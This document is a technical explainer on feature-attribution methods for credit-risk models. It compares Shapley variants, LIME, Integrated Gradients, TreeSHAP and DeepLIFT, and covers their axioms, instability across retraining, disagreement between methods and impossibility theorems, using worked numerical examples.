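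Both attributions satisfy every axiom. In the conditional column, D and Z have the same effect in every coalition, so symmetry requires equal numbers. The dummy axiom doesn't prevent this, because Z changes v even though it never changes f. Janzing and colleagues work through an equivalent example and conclude that the axiom should hold for the model itself. Sundararajan and Najmi restate the dummy axiom this way, requiring zero attribution for any feature the model doesn't use. The single-reference and marginal versions always meet this requirement, but the conditional version can fail it.

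Such a failure can hide discrimination. Merrick and Taly describe a model that screens job applicants for a moving company and recommends all of the men and none of the women. All the good lifters in the applicant pool are men. For a man who lifts well, the conditional version gives 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to lifting, as if the model used both equally. The marginal version gives 0.10 to being male and nothing to lifting.

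### True to the model or true to the data?

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither marginal nor conditional attributions are right in general. They call marginal attributions true to the model and conditional attributions true to the data.

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal version by distinguishing a person's real characteristics from the values someone enters into the program. A real delinquency may go together with many other things, but changing the entry for D leaves the other entries as they were, and the program's output depends only on the entries. An entry's effect on the output is therefore the marginal one, and calculating it requires no theory of how the characteristics influence one another. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages but approximated them with marginal ones, which are easier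 to compute. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was the right definition, and they criticise later attempts to "improve" it by estimating the conditional averages more accurately.

Chen and colleagues tested both versions on a model of loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution and reset them to the population average one at a time in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was almost bound to happen because the model was linear on the scale they measured, and in a linear model, a feature's marginal attribution is exactly how much the output changes when that feature is reset to its average. The experiment shows that marginal attributions are useful for choosing which features to reset, but it isn't independent evidence that they are better explanations.

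The main objection to the marginal version is that it relies on combinations of features that don't occur. In the example, it uses the score of a person with a delinquency and no postcode flag, and there is no such person. Consider three formulas: 3·D, 3·Z and 103·D − 100·Z. Because D always equals Z, all three give every real applicant the same score. Their marginal attributions for the same applicant are very different:

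| Formula | Marginal D | Marginal Z | Conditional D | Conditional Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3·D | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3·Z | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 103·D − 100·Z | 51.5 | −50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Someone who cares only about how the lender scores real people could reasonably find 51.5 and −50 absurd. But the conditional version can't show whether a lender uses delinquencies or postcodes, so an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses the postcode flag needs the marginal version. An auditor can still learn something from the conditional version about whether flagged people get higher scores.

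Chen and colleagues illustrate this second use with health data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The conditional version still assigned some credit to body mass index because it correlates with the features in the model. They suggest that the same effect could reveal a model's indirect dependence on a sensitive feature its developer excluded, although they acknowledge that simpler correlation checks can do this too.

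The conditional version also suits research in which the model is only a means of studying something else. Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a type of model that tends to select one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Ranking the genes by conditional attribution recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal attribution. Crediting a feature the model ignores can help a biologist choose which genes to test, but a lender that did so when explaining a refusal would be making a false statement about its formula.

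Conditional averages are also hard to estimate. If nobody else in the data has an applicant's exact income, the average for that income includes only the applicant. When this is true of every feature, whichever feature comes first gets the whole difference, and all the features end up with equal attributions whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi point this out and describe the usual remedy, averaging over people with similar values. They found that the attributions then depend on how similar the values have to be.

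A third option uses knowledge of how features affect one another. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) argues that marginal attributions ignore how changing one feature may change another in the real world. For example, a card company might cut a customer's credit limit in response to a delinquency, which raises the share of the limit in use. Causal Shapley values credit the delinquency with this indirect effect and report it separately from the direct one. They require the analyst to know which features influence which, and two analysts with different causal assumptions can get different attributions from the same formula.

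### How badly does correlation affect popular methods?

Cickovic and Serafino argue in *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, that four popular methods implicitly assume independent features: SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots (which show how a model's average prediction changes with one feature) and permutation importance (the loss of accuracy from shuffling a feature's values). Both authors work in the Bank's Model Review and Development Division, but the views are their own.

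One study used two artificial datasets, each with 50,000 rows, 50 features and an outcome equal to a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent in one dataset and mostly weakly correlated in the other, with a median correlation of about 0.2. The researchers trained four kinds of model on each dataset, ranked the features with each attribution method, and compared the top ten with the true ranking. They repeated this process 500 times. With independent features, agreement was close to 1, where 1 means an identical order. With correlated features, median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative. In many runs, one of the three most important features fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

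These results should worry anyone who uses attributions to learn what causes defaults. They are weaker evidence about faithfulness, because Cickovic and Serafino compared the rankings with the formula that generated the data, not with what each model had learned. If a model relies on a correlated substitute for the true cause, an attribution to the substitute is faithful to the model but counts as an error in this experiment. Marginal attributions require independent features only when they are used to estimate conditional attributions, not when they are used to describe how a program responds to its inputs.

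Cickovic and Serafino recommend reporting explanations for groups of related features and testing how the output changes when the inputs do. They consider the conditional and causal versions too resource-intensive and fragile for routine use.

### What happens when the lender retrains the model?

Lenders retrain their models as new data arrive, and training usually involves some randomness. When two features carry much the same information, one training run may rely on the first and the next run on the second. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that this prevents any ranking of correlated features from having three desirable properties at once:

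- Faithful: whenever a model's attributions give one feature more importance than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training process might produce.
- Complete: the ranking decides every pair of features, with no ties.

Importance here means a feature's overall importance in a model, such as its average absolute attribution across many cases. The theorem assumes that, for any two features in a correlated group, the first is more important in some possible model and the second is more important in another. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property.

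To prove this, suppose one model gives more importance to feature D and another gives more to feature Z. A complete ranking must put one feature higher, say D. A stable ranking must then put D higher for both models. But a ranking faithful to the model that relies more on Z must put Z higher, which is a contradiction.

Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each logical step. Their project contains 305 theorems and lemmas and uses 16 axioms. The central theorem uses none of these axioms, only the Rashomon property. The axioms support further results, such as rough estimates of how strongly a model favours one correlated feature over another. For two features with a correlation of 0.9, the basic formula predicts that a model built from decision trees will use the favoured feature 5.3 times as often as the other, but in experiments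 the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5.

The theorem depends mainly on this assumption. Caraker and colleagues argue that the assumption holds whenever two correlated features are interchangeable in the data and the training process is random and has no built-in preference between them. In the example where D always equals Z, the formulas 3·D and 3·Z fit the data equally well and rank the two features in opposite orders.

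Conditional attributions don't generally avoid the problem. They tie D and Z when the two always match, which violates completeness. But if Z matched D in only nine files out of ten, the conditional attributions for our applicant would be 0.9 for D and 0.6 for Z under the formula 3·D, and the reverse under 3·Z. Caraker and colleagues prove that the theorem also applies to conditional attributions when the two features have equal effects and play the same causal role.

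However, correlation alone is not enough to make features change order between training runs. Caraker and colleagues found three pairs of correlated features in data on 32,581 loans from the lender Lending Club, and none of the pairs changed order. Borrowers' age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important in the models. In another test, they turned off the random sampling of rows and features during training, and all 50 models gave identical rankings.

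They simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income features and three unrelated ones, then trained 25 models. Of the 6,602 applicants whom the lender refused, 43.2 percent would have received a different main reason depending on which model the lender used. These differing reasons could all still be faithful, since each could correctly describe the model that produced it.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging attributions over at least 25 models and reporting ties where the order remains uncertain. This makes the reasons more stable, but the average describes how models of this kind tend to behave, and the particular model used to refuse the applicant may differ from it.

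In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) measured the stability of SHAP rankings on real records from 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan. They trained 100 models with the same settings but different random seeds, and ranked 79 features by the sum of their absolute SHAP values. The models were almost equally good at telling defaulters from other customers, with scores between 0.774 and 0.781 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The credit limit ranked first in 96 models and second in the other four. The lowest-ranked features also barely changed rank, but in the middle, an indicator that the customer was using revolving credit in August 2005 took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st.

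Overall agreement among the 100 rankings was high, at 0.9775 on a scale from 0 to 1. But Lin and Wang measured importance across all accounts together. They didn't test whether individual customers would get the same main reasons from each model, and those reasons can change even when the overall ranking stays the same. They advise lenders to be cautious about giving customers a reason based on a feature whose rank is high but unstable.

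## How do the main attribution methods differ?

Attribution methods differ in which inputs they run through the model and in how they turn the results into one number per feature. Some need only the model's scores, while others need its internals, which an outside auditor rarely has. The calculations below compare the refused applicant with the approved one, using the formula 4·U·H + 3·D. Several methods use small changes to the inputs, so the formula now also accepts values between 0 and 1.

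### Removing a feature or nudging it

The simplest method is the removal calculation from the first section:

φ(i) = f(x) − f(x with feature i set to its reference value)

Removal requires query access and one score per feature, plus the original score. It gave 4 for high card use (U), 4 for the short history (H), 3 for the delinquency (D) and 0 for the postcode flag (Z). These add up to 11 rather than the applicant's score of 7 because removal counts the interaction's 4 points twice.

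The gradient is the rate at which the score changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed:

φ(i) = ∂f/∂x(i)

For a neural network, one backward pass through the layers gives the gradient for every feature and takes about as much computation as scoring the case again. This requires access to the model's internals. An auditor with only query access can approximate the gradients by changing each input slightly, provided the system accepts intermediate values.

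In the running example, the gradients are 4·H for U, 4·U for H, 3 for D and 0 for Z. They equal 4, 4, 3 and 0 for the refused applicant, and 0, 0, 3 and 0 for the approved one. These match the removal and addition effects only because the score changes in a straight line when any one feature changes alone. When the model curves, the gradient can be close to zero even for a feature with a large effect. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model with one feature, x, and an output of 1 − e^(−5x). Raising x from 0 to 1 increases the output by 0.993, but the curve is almost flat at x = 1, where the gradient is only 0.034.

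### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight line from the reference r to the explained case x:

φ(i) = (x(i) − r(i)) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x(i) at the point r + α·(x − r) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the explained case. In the running example, U and H both equal α along the line, so the gradients for U and H are both 4α, which averages 2. D's gradient is always 3. The attributions are therefore 2, 2, 3 and 0. They add up to 7, the difference in score between the reference and the explained case, because together they account for all the small changes in score along the line.

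Software approximates the integral in steps, typically 20 to 300, and each step needs a backward pass. With 20 steps and the gradient taken at the end of each, U and H get 2.1 instead of 2, and the total is 7.2. The numerical error is visible as the excess over 7. A single step gives 4, 4, 3 and 0, the same as the gradient at the applicant.

Integrated Gradients matches the Shapley value here, but it doesn't always. Suppose the formula were 4·U²·H + 3·D. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, every real applicant would get the same score as before, and the Shapley values would still be 2, 2, 3 and 0. Integrated Gradients would give 8/3 to U and 4/3 to H, because its result depends on scores for inputs between 0 and 1, such as half a short history, which the lender never sees.

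The method also requires a usable gradient. Sundararajan and Najmi note that this rules out models built from decision trees, whose output is flat between thresholds and jumps at each one. Many credit models are built from decision trees.

### LIME and KernelSHAP

LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case. The software makes altered copies of the case, scores them, and gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. It then looks for the weighted sum of features that best predicts the scores:

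minimise Σ π(z) · [f(z) − φ(0) − Σ φ(i)·z(i)]² + a penalty for complexity

In the binary version of LIME, z(i) is 1 if the copy keeps feature i and 0 if it takes the reference value. π(z) is the copy's weight, φ(0) is a constant, and the other coefficients are the attributions. LIME needs only query access to the model, and it usually makes thousands of queries.

The weights can change the explanation. With no complexity penalty and equal weights on every copy, the fit for the refused applicant gives 2, 2, 3 and 0. If each removed feature divides a copy's weight by three, the fit gives 3, 3, 3 and 0, so the three reasons tie. If the weights fall so steeply that only the original and the copies with one feature removed affect the fit, it gives 4, 4, 3 and 0.

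KernelSHAP uses the same kind of fit with weights chosen to produce Shapley values. For n features, a coalition of k features gets this weight:

π = (n − 1) / [C(n, k) · k · (n − k)]

C(n, k) is the number of coalitions of size k. With four features, coalitions of one or three each get a weight of 1/4 and pairs each get 1/8. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and full coalitions, so the fit must match the scores of the reference and the applicant exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that fitting all the coalitions this way yields the exact Shapley values.

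KernelSHAP and the equal-weight fit both give 2, 2, 3 and 0 in the running example, but they give different results when there is a three-way interaction. Suppose the score is 12·U·H·D, so the applicant scores 12 and anyone without all three problems scores 0. The Shapley value of each feature is 4. In the equal-weight fit, each coefficient is the feature's Banzhaf value, which is the average score with the feature present minus the average score with it absent, or 12/4 − 0 = 3. The constant is −3, so the fitted formula predicts 6 for the applicant instead of 12, and −3 for the reference instead of 0. With three features, KernelSHAP also gives equal weight to the six coalitions between the reference and the applicant, so the difference between 3 and 4 comes entirely from the requirement that it match the scores of those two exactly.

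Default settings can also change what the software computes. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, turned off defaults in LIME and KernelSHAP before comparing them. By default, LIME divides each continuous feature into four bins and explains the prediction by which bin the case falls in. Without binning, each LIME coefficient is a slope per standard deviation of the feature, not a share of the score. KernelSHAP selects features by default, which can set some attributions to exactly zero and break efficiency.

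### TreeSHAP and DeepLIFT

A decision tree is a series of tests on features that leads to a final score, called a leaf. TreeSHAP uses this structure to compute Shapley values without trying every coalition. According to Sarpong and Commey, its running time grows with the number of trees times the number of leaves times the square of the depth. For 100 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of 6, that is about 230,000 steps, whereas 20 features have more than a million coalitions. TreeSHAP needs access to the trees themselves.

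TreeSHAP has two variants. The interventional variant uses the marginal value function from the previous section and a reference population, and its running time grows with the size of that population. When a split tests an absent feature, the path-dependent variant follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it, using counts stored in the tree. Sundararajan and Najmi found the method's original assumptions unclear, and Lundberg told them that it assumes "the distribution generated by the tree".

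This assumption can make the attribution depend on the order of the splits. For example, a tree can compute 4·U·H by testing U first, then testing H if U is 1. Half the training cases have high card use, half have a short history, and U and H have the same value in nine cases out of ten. U and H are therefore interchangeable in both the formula and the data. The table shows the average score that each variant assigns to each coalition.

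| Features present | Path-dependent | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| U | 3.6 | 2 |
| H | 2 | 2 |
| U and H | 4 | 4 |

With only U present, the path-dependent variant follows the branch for high card use. In that branch, 90 percent of the training cases also have a short history, so the value is 3.6. With only H present, half the cases go to the leaf worth 0 and half to the leaf worth 4, so the value is 2. The resulting attributions are 1.9 for U and 0.3 for H, and they would be reversed if the tree tested H first. The interventional variant gives 1.1 to each feature, whichever one the tree tests first.

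The path-dependent variant can also credit a feature that has no effect on the score. A tree for 3·D might split on the postcode flag first and then on the delinquency in both branches. This can happen when training limits each split to a random subset of features. If the flag and the delinquency each occur in half the files and match in nine out of ten, the flag gets 0.6 and the delinquency 0.9. Without the redundant split, they get 0 and 1.5. Both trees give every applicant the same score, so auditors can't tell from queries alone which attribution the variant would produce.

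DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks, compares each unit's activity in the explained case with its activity in the reference, then propagates the differences through the network in a single backward pass. For example, a network could compute 4·max(0, U + H − 1) + 3·D, which gives the same scores as the running example when every feature is 0 or 1. Between the reference and the applicant, U + H − 1 rises from −1 to 1, while the output of the max function rises from 0 to 1. DeepLIFT divides the change in output by the change in input and uses the result, 1/2, in place of the gradient. U and H therefore each get 4 · 1/2 = 2, and D gets 3.

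### Which axioms does each method keep?

In the table, the axioms apply to the model's scores, not to the value function. The compute listed is for explaining one case, with one reference case if the method uses a reference.

| Method | Access | Cost | Efficiency | Symmetry | Dummy | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | queries | n + 1 scores | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Gradient | internals | 1 backward pass | no | yes | yes | yes |
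| Integrated Gradients | internals | 20–300 backward passes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| LIME | queries | thousands of scores | only with KernelSHAP's weights | depends on settings | depends on settings | without feature selection |
| KernelSHAP, all coalitions | queries | 2ⁿ scores | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| KernelSHAP, sampled | queries | 1 score per coalition | yes | approximately | approximately | if the sample is fixed |
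| TreeSHAP, interventional | internals | trees × leaves × depth² | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| TreeSHAP, path-dependent | internals | trees × leaves × depth² | yes | no | no | yes, across trees |
| DeepLIFT | internals | 1 backward pass | yes | depends on network | depends on network | yes |

Sarpong and Commey published a similar table in July 2026, and most of its entries match the ones here. They give TreeSHAP a single row that satisfies every axiom listed here, which is correct for the interventional variant but not the path-dependent one. They leave symmetry blank for gradients, although two interchangeable features with equal values always have equal gradients. They mark the dummy axiom as conditional for removal because their entry covers patches of an image, and a patch can mix pixels that matter with pixels that don't. They also leave symmetry blank for LIME, but it holds if the fit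 uses every coalition, treats features alike and skips feature selection.

LIME can fail the dummy axiom even without sampling error. For example, the penalty 4·U·H doesn't depend on the postcode flag, which is also in the file. If the fit gives equal weight to every non-empty coalition of U, H and the flag, the flag gets half a point instead of zero.

Sarpong and Commey mark all four axioms as satisfied for DeepLIFT. But they note that DeepLIFT is guaranteed to give identical attributions to two networks with identical outputs only under certain rules and architectures. Where that guarantee fails, symmetry and the dummy axiom can fail too. Subtracting one such network from the other gives a network that always outputs 0, so no feature has any effect, yet the attributions don't cancel.

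Integrated Gradients satisfies all four axioms and can still differ from the Shapley value, as the formula with U² showed. This is consistent with Shapley's theorem, which covers only rules that use the coalitions' values alone, because Integrated Gradients also uses the model's scores at points between coalitions. An auditor who confirms that a provider's method satisfies the four axioms therefore still doesn't know which attribution to expect.

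### How far is the estimate from the exact value?

For a model with n features and no structure that simplifies the calculation, computing an exact Shapley value requires evaluating up to 2ⁿ coalitions of features, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible above 20 features. Software therefore usually estimates the value from a sample of coalitions.

One way is to draw random orders of the features and average each feature's marginal contributions. In the running example, U contributes 4 points if it comes after H and 0 otherwise, so its estimate after M orders has a standard error of 2/√M, or 0.2 points with 100 orders. The delinquency's estimate is always exactly 3 because the delinquency doesn't interact with the other features. With only ten orders, U or H would come out above 3 in about 11 percent of runs, and the report would wrongly rank that feature above the delinquency.

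Efficiency doesn't reveal this kind of error. Suppose KernelSHAP explains the penalty 4·U·H for an applicant who also has the postcode flag, Z, and the software samples only U alone, H alone, and U with Z, which all score 0. The best fit that matches the two end scores gives 0 to U, 2 to H and 2 to Z. These correctly add up to 4, but half the penalty has gone to a feature the formula ignores. Real samples are much larger, but the software forces the total to be right whatever the sample size.

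Patel measured the noise in practice by explaining the same 120 people repeatedly. The model was a random forest that used 12 features from 1994 US census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. KernelSHAP used 1,500 sampled coalitions and 40 reference cases, so each explanation required 60,000 scores and took about 2.5 seconds. LIME used 5,000 altered copies and was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs. These results apply to those settings, which did not give the two methods equal computation.

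The noise can hide real changes. Patel replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band, using six different sets of bands. KernelSHAP's attribution for age changed by more than its noise in all six, but LIME's did in only two. In the other four, someone who ran LIME once before the replacement and once after could have mistaken random variation for an effect of the bands.

Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, construct confidence intervals for a feature's average absolute or average squared SHAP value across a population. The absolute version is harder because the absolute value has a corner at zero, so they replace it with a smooth curve that approaches it as the amount of data grows. The intervals don't apply to one applicant's attribution. They also concern the true relationship between features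 and outcomes, which can only be estimated from data, rather than the scores of a particular lender's model.

For a single case, guaranteed bounds on a feature's exact Shapley value are possible if the model is a neural network and its internals are available. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) divides the coalitions into groups and bounds the feature's marginal contribution in each group using network verification, a set of techniques for proving limits on a network's output. The weighted sum of these bounds gives a lower and an upper bound on the Shapley value. The algorithm then splits groups until the two bounds are close enough or meet.

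In the running example, U's marginal contribution always lies between 0 and 4, so the first bounds on its Shapley value are 0 and 4. Splitting the coalitions by whether they contain H gives two groups, each with half the total weight. U contributes 0 to every coalition in one group and 4 to every coalition in the other, so its value is 2. D always contributes 3, so its value is 3 without any split.

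Boetius and colleagues compared the algorithm with enumerating every coalition, using 100 reference cases and a graphics processor with 48 GB of memory. The times below are medians over ten cases.

| Data | Features | Hidden layers | Enumeration | Verified SHAP, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 20 | one of 8 units | 9 s | 20 s |
| Credit card default | 23 | three of 64 units | out of memory | 133 s |
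| Automobiles | 25 | two of 32 units | out of memory | 316 s |
| Sonar signals | 60 | two of 32 units | out of memory | not within 600 s |

For the sonar data, the algorithm took 13 seconds to bound every attribution to within 10 percent of the network's output. It found no tight bounds for three other datasets, which have 28, 56 and 58 features. On data about mushrooms, computing exact values took 25 seconds for a network made of straight-line pieces and 670 seconds for a same-sized network built from smooth curves. A single KernelSHAP run is much faster, but KernelSHAP ran out of memory before it could match the algorithm's accuracy on the three largest problems with exact answers.

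These networks are small, but two of them use the kind of data lenders hold. A lender with a similar network could prove that its numbers are the Shapley values for the reference it chose, but it would still have to justify that reference.

### How often do methods disagree?

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) drew wide attention to this problem. It reports interviews with 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and twenty-one had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods could not be compared. They said methods disagreed when the top features or their order differed, or when the signs were opposite. One recalled a loan refusal where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation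 and against it in another.

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets and eight models. According to Sarpong and Commey, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. In 86 percent of responses to a separate survey of 24 data scientists, people either resolved disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve them.

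Two methods can have a low correlation even when both are correct. In the running example, the removal scores and the Shapley values are both exact, yet their rank correlation is only 0.33. Sarpong and Commey make the same point about gradients and KernelSHAP, which compute different quantities, so there is no reason to expect them to agree.

Attribution methods can agree much more when they are closely related. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compared DeepLIFT with GradientSHAP, which averages Integrated Gradients over many references. The two methods ranked the sensor channels in a sleep recording very similarly. The comparison used one randomly chosen event from one person, so it is weak evidence of how often such methods agree.

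Disagreement between methods is separate from the instability under retraining described earlier, which Caraker and colleagues found in 68 percent of 77 public datasets.

Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking whether two methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features before concluding that they really disagree. One method may explain a probability and the other an untransformed score. The next check is whether they use the same value function and reference, and the last is to compare each estimate with one from a much larger sample. An auditor who receives only a list of attributions can't make any of these checks without asking the provider how it produced them.

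## Do the axioms make an attribution true of the model?

An attribution can satisfy every axiom and still poorly predict what the model would do if the case changed slightly. For example, suppose a risk score depends only on the applicant's card balance. The applicant owes $1,000 and the reference person owes nothing. The table shows three models the lender might be using. Each model's score follows one straight line from $0 to $500 and another from $500 to $1,000.

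| Model | Score at $0 | Score at $500 | Score at $900 | Score at $1,000 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Peaked | 0 | 2 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Dipped | 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | −2 |

With one feature, efficiency alone determines the attribution, which is the applicant's score minus the reference score. The balance therefore has an attribution of 1 point under both the steady and peaked models. But if the applicant pays off $100, the score falls by 0.1 under the steady model and rises by 0.2 under the peaked one. The dipped model gives the same scores as the steady one at every balance from $500 to $1,000, yet its attribution is −2.

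Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that efficiency and the dummy axiom force the same result for any model that uses only one of its features, however many it has.

When features can only be 0 or 1, interactions cause the same problem. Compare the running example with another formula:

risk score = 4·U·H + 3·D

risk score = 5·U + 5·H − 6·U·H + 3·D

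Both formulas give the refused applicant 7 points and the approved applicant 0. Both also give Shapley values of 2 for high card use (U), 2 for the short history (H), 3 for the delinquency (D) and 0 for the postcode flag (Z). But correcting the card use lowers the refused applicant's score from 7 to 3 under the running example and raises it to 8 under the other formula.

### An impossibility theorem

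Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem affects every method with two properties:

- Complete: the method satisfies the efficiency axiom, measured from the model's average output over the reference population.
- Linear: if the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

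Shapley values with the marginal value function have both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients under mild conditions. The theorem does not involve symmetry.

The theorem treats reading an attribution as a statistical test. A user has two hypotheses about how the model behaves near the case, such as "the score rises with the balance" and "the score falls with the balance". The user sees the attribution and applies some rule to decide whether to reject the first hypothesis. The rule may involve chance, like a coin toss. Two numbers measure how good it is:

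- Specificity is the probability that the user keeps the first hypothesis when it is true.
- Sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects the first hypothesis when the other one is true.

Both are worst-case figures, taken over all the models that fit the hypothesis in question. Someone who ignores the attribution and rejects the first hypothesis 30 percent of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. Any such guesser's two numbers add up to 1. The theorem states that no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can do better:

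specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around the case and that some of the reference population lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the lender could be using any model that has the hypothesised behaviour near the case and consists of a few straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can represent such models, but the theorem doesn't apply to linear models because they can't.

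The proof generalises the steady and peaked models. It starts with any behaviour near the case and any number as the attribution. The model's output can still be changed outside the neighbourhood, which changes its average over the reference population. Since the attribution is the case's output minus this average, the right change produces the chosen number. We can therefore always build one model that rises near the case and another that falls, both with the same attribution. Any rule must treat the two models alike. If it rejects the first hypothesis with probability h, its specificity is at most 1 − h and its sensitivity is at most h.

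Models built from decision trees produce steps instead of sloping lines, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover them. But a stepped version of the peaked model would mislead an applicant in the same way. The theorem also needs only one model and one case, unlike Caraker and colleagues' result on correlated features, which concerns rankings that must hold across retrained models.

Gradients avoid this particular problem. They don't depend on a reference, so the model's behaviour far from the case can't affect them. Bilodeau and colleagues show that if the model has a gradient at the case, a test based on it can always determine whether the output is sensitive to a feature, provided the neighbourhood is small enough.

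### How often does the attribution mislead?

A worst-case theorem does not show how common misleading models are. Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated how often an attribution has the wrong sign in a simple family of models, a·xⁿ − x, where a is drawn at random from a bell curve centred on 0 and the case being explained is x = 1. If x averages 0 and xⁿ averages between 1/2 and 1 in the reference population, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs in 25 to 50 percent of the models. For example, if the model is x² − x and x² averages 0.64, the attribution is −0.64 although the output is rising at x = 1.

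They then tested neural networks trained on eight standard datasets. Five were tables, including one of credit approvals, and three were collections of images. They trained ten networks on each dataset, and the networks that classified cases were between 80 and 100 percent accurate on average. For 20 test cases per dataset, they asked two questions about each feature, or about a sample of ten pixels in an image:

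- Does raising the feature increase the output more than lowering it does?
- Is the output unusually sensitive to the feature, varying more than it does for 80 percent of comparable changes?

They found the true answers by scoring 20 copies of each case, with the feature moved up or down by as much as 10 percent of its range. Then they checked how well the attributions predicted these answers, using 40 cut-offs for what counts as a high attribution.

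SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance in almost every experiment. On the tabular data, gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the case) sometimes did much better. On the images, every method was close to chance. Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the reference than with zeros, but both versions were often near chance.

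These results show that ordinary training doesn't remove the problem. Both questions were about the effects of small changes, so the results are evidence only against using SHAP to predict those effects, but people do use it that way. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite work on eligibility rules for cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and others took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the trial's measure of survival.

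Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly. Suppose a user wants to know whether changing a feature by up to δ can change the output by at least ε. Assume that the output never changes faster than L per unit of the feature. A test that scores n randomly chosen values never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with this probability:

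1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))ⁿ

The fraction 2ε/(L·δ) is the share of the range in which the effect must be visible, because an output that changes at a limited speed can't rise to ε and return to zero instantly. If L is 1, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, the share is 40 percent, and five queries have a 92 percent chance of detecting the effect. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes about 20,000 queries to raise the chance above 90 percent. Auditors with query access can use the same approach.

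### Does an attribution claim anything about small changes?

One reply to the theorem is that a Shapley value is meant to compare the case with a reference, not to measure a slope. In the card balance example, that comparison is correct. Paying off the whole $1,000 lowers the score by 1 point under both the steady and the peaked model, which matches the attribution of 1.

This reply works for additive models, which are sums of functions that each use one feature. In an additive model, the marginal Shapley value of feature i is

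φ(i) = f(i)(x(i)) − the average of f(i) over the reference population

where f(i) is the feature's own function. With a single reference, this is exactly how much the score drops when the feature returns to its reference value. The same reading fails when features interact. The two formulas with identical attributions of 2 for card use differ on this very comparison, since returning card use to its reference value lowers the score by 4 under one and raises it by 1 under the other.

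For additive models, the problem therefore disappears only if the user asks about a return to the reference. It remains for small changes, because the steady and peaked models are themselves additive, and so are the models Bilodeau and colleagues construct in their proof. For small changes, the problem depends on how much the model curves. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that, for a smooth model, any attribution that satisfies efficiency, linearity and the dummy axiom equals the slope times the distance from the reference, plus a remainder. If the method also responds only gradually to changes in the model, the remainder is at most proportional to the model's greatest curvature. A linear model has no curvature, so its attributions reveal its slopes exactly.

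Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that efficiency and the dummy axiom are too restrictive, and they keep only linearity. They choose attributions for simple models that output 1 inside a box of feature values and 0 outside it, then add these up to explain more complex models. In their two-feature illustration, a feature's attribution is the model's average output when that feature keeps its actual value and the other varies evenly over its whole range. But this can give a nonzero attribution to a feature the model ignores. If the score is 3·D and both D and the postcode flag can vary between 0 and 1, an applicant with a delinquency gets 3 for the delinquency and 1.5 for the flag, because the score averages 1.5 as D varies. A lender could hardly use this version to show that postcodes played no part in a refusal.

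### Reading many attributions together

*INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) replies to the impossibility results by treating attributions as functions over many cases instead of isolated numbers. Suppose a user also has the attribution for someone who owes $900. Between $900 and $1,000, the balance's attribution rises from 0.9 to 1 under the steady model but falls from 1.2 to 1 under the peaked model, so the user can tell whether the score is rising or falling. In an additive model, a feature's attributions differ from its own function by a constant, so plotting them against the feature's values shows the function's exact shape.

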